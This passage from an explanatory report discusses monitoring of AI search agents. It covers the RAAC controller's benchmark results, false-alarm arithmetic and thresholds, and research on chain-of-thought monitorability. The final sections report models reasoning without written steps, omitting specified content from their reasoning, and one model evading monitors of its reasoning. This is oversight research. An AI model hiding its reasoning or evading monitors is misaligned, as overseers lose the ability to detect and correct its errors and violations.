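Soudani and colleagues tested two automatic responses in RAAC (Retrieval-Aware Agent Controller). After each turn, a language model acting as the controller receives the signals from that turn and earlier ones, and chooses whether to continue, intervene or stop. If it intervenes, another model call generates a criticism of the search so far and a substantially different query. The software runs this query and adds the criticism, query and results to the chain. If the controller stops the search, the agent has to answer from what it has found.

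The table shows the results on BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark with a fixed collection of documents.

| Agent | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with RAAC | Searches alone | Searches with RAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-Report | 11.7% | 12.0% | 14.4 | 18.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.0% | 26.4% | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| AgentCPM-Explore | 30.5% | 29.7% | 29.6 | 21.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.0% | 34.9% | 50.3 | 36.8 |
| ReAct | 35.7% | 39.1% | 35.3 | 25.4 |
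| WebWeaver | 47.8% | 51.3% | 75.0 | 50.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 37.9% | 47.9% | 77.8 | 33.6 |

On average, accuracy rose by about three percentage points while the number of searches fell from 44 to 30. The accuracy gains were statistically significant for four agents: gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4.7, WebWeaver and Tongyi DeepResearch. AgentCPM-Report searched more with the controller because it had tended to stop too early. Soudani and colleagues estimate that the controller's model calls added about 10% to the time the agent spent on reasoning and retrieval.

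Some of the improvement may come from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than from monitoring. The controller and the model that wrote the new queries both ran on it. Five of the seven agents ran on other models, so they received help from Claude as well as a warning that they were stuck. ReAct and WebWeaver already used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they are a better test of monitoring. Each gained about 3.5 points, though ReAct's gain was not significant.

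The controller could also make results worse. On NeuCLIR, another retrieval benchmark, it halved the number of searches by AgentCPM-Explore, and the share of relevant documents it found fell from 52.1% to 42.5%. This loss was significant, although Soudani and colleagues describe performance as improving or staying on par for every agent. Among the BrowseComp-Plus runs that the controller stopped, 35% found more relevant documents than the same agent had found without the controller, and 18% found fewer. Agents' results vary from run to run, so some of these gains and losses are probably due to chance.

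A controller with poor signals did worse than no controller. When Soudani and colleagues removed document novelty and kept the other signals, WebWeaver's accuracy fell to 43.2%, below the 47.8% it achieved alone. Accuracy also fell below the no-controller level for gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7. In each case the number of searches fell sharply, so the controller was probably stopping too soon.

Coverage helped only in some settings. BrowseComp-Plus supplies the conditions of each question, but a language model had to write them for the other two datasets. On those two, all four agents tested found more relevant documents when the controller ignored coverage. Ordinary users' questions don't come with a list of conditions either, so a developer serving them would be in the same position.

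The trace should mark steps that a controller inserts, because someone debugging it later could otherwise mistake the controller's criticism and query for the agent's own.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose that a check wrongly flags 1% of sound steps and that its errors are independent. The chance that it flags at least one step in a sound run of 200 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

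A check that wrongly flags 1% of sound steps would raise an alarm in 87% of sound 200-step runs, with an average of two false alarms per run. Runs of this length are realistic. If each search counts as three steps, WebWeaver and Tongyi DeepResearch both averaged more than 200 steps per question on BrowseComp-Plus without the controller. An error rate of 1% is also optimistic, since Zhan and colleagues' claim check was wrong about 4.8% of the claims in its easier test. To flag no more than 5% of sound 200-step runs, a check could err on only about one sound step in 3,900.

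Few steps in a long chain contain real errors, so most alarms will be false. The next table shows this for 1,000 invented runs of 200 steps each. Two hundred of the runs contain one decisive error each, and all other steps are sound. The strict check uses a higher threshold, so it raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors.

| | Loose check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.05% |
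| Decisive errors caught | 80% | 50% |
| Sound runs with at least one alarm | 87% | 10% |
| Total alarms | about 2,160 | about 200 |
| Alarms that point to a real error | 7% | 50% |
| Time to review them at two minutes each | 72 hours | 7 hours |

The loose check flags more errors, but more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. A reviewer who notices this may start to dismiss the alarms without reading them, and so catch fewer errors.

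The right threshold depends on the response. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged step is wrong, $B$ the net benefit of acting if it is, and $C$ the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

Suppose catching an error saves 20 minutes. If an unnecessary search wastes one minute, the software should search again whenever $p$ is above about 5%, so even the loose check is good enough. If an unnecessary interruption wastes ten minutes of a person's time, $p$ has to be above 33%, and only the strict check is good enough. One monitor could use both thresholds, searching again automatically after a weak alarm and alerting a person after a strong one.

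RAAC fits this pattern. On BrowseComp-Plus it intervened in or stopped about 96% of the runs. That rate would overwhelm any human reviewer but is tolerable for an automatic response that takes little compute. Stopping a run should require a stricter threshold than redirecting it, because an agent can recover from an unnecessary search but not from being stopped too early.

The 87% figure assumes that false alarms are independent. If a check tends to misjudge a certain kind of question, its false alarms will cluster. An average of two per run could mean 20 in each of a tenth of the runs and none in the rest. Fewer runs would then have a false alarm, but reviewers would have the same total number to review.

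Independence also determines how much a second check helps. If the second check confirms only 10% of the false alarms, the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1% of sound steps, and the share of sound 200-step runs with an alarm falls to 18%. The benefit will be smaller if the same passages cause errors in both checks. Waiting for two alarms in a row works for stagnation, which lasts for many turns, but could miss a single misreading like the one at step 4.

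### Monitorability

A monitor can only use what the system exposes. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This definition covers ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorized actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the same institute, defines monitorability more narrowly, as the extent to which a monitor can catch a system doing something undesirable.

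A chain can be monitorable without being faithful. The thought "the designer is Lund" may not reflect what led the model to Lund, but a monitor can still use it to catch the mistake.

Written reasoning has been one of the most useful things to monitor. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called such monitoring promising but possibly fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Later that year, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the reasoning was substantially more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs in almost every setting studied. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor.

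Written reasoning could become less useful for monitoring if a model can solve problems without writing the steps down, or if it can control what its written reasoning looks like (*controllability*). Researchers use both abilities as indirect measures, because neither directly measures how many mistakes a monitor would catch.

In March 2026, the evidence on controllability was reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. The models followed these instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Larger models did somewhat better, but controllability fell when models reasoned for longer. OpenAI did not know why the rates were low or whether they would stay low, and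 noted that following an instruction is only a stand-in for what a model might do on its own.

Newer figures, all from the same test, show a large increase. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, when reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The March figures are not directly comparable because they did not use this range of lengths.

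In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) examined possible reasons in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which studthe effects of training and architecture on the two abilities. Models became better at reasoning without written steps when initial training improved their text prediction and when developers made certain changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase controllability. The researchers conclude that as models become more capable, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

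The finding about reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the March study, in which a small mathematics model's controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during this kind of training. Both results can be true if the effect depends on the model and on what the training rewards. In that case, the amount of training alone would not reliably predict a new model's controllability.

The UK institute reached a similar conclusion on 2 December from its own tests of models before their release. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that support monitoring were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take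 such a student an estimated six minutes.

In the same account, the institute reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It tested this only when models were explicitly instructed to do it, and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

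Models with more control over their written reasoning are also not always harder to catch. In some tests in OpenAI's November study, they were no more successful against monitors than models with less control, according to the Russian business publication Инк. Direct tests are therefore more informative than either indirect measure. In some direct tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

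Showing a monitor a model's reasoning as well as its actions can help or hurt detection. According to Exame, in an AISI simulation GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it reviewed only the actions, but 51% when it also received the full reasoning. AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, which would make one less useful as a check on another. Exame also cites tests presented at the ICML conference in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the actions. A developer could therefore test a monitor both ways on chains with known errors before deciding what to show it.

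In search chains, the decline matters most between a search result and the next query. Models have never needed to write down an inference as short as "the designer is Lund", and Claude 3.5 Haiku could already identify the state containing Dallas without writing "Texas". As models improve, they could also stop writing down longer inferences, such as a comparison of several conflicting sources. A check for unsupported claims would then have fewer claims to examine.

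The developer's software could still read the queries and results, because a model can't search without sending a query. If the footbridge model went straight from reading the two pages to searching for "Karl Lund's employer", a monitor could compare that query with the question and page A, and flag the choice of Lund. Novelty, query diversity and similarity to the question do not depend on written thoughts either.

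Developers can also choose systems that reveal more of their reasoning. OpenAI's 2025 study found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation, which may be too expensive for a service with millions of requests but acceptable for a research question where a wrong answer would have serious consequences.
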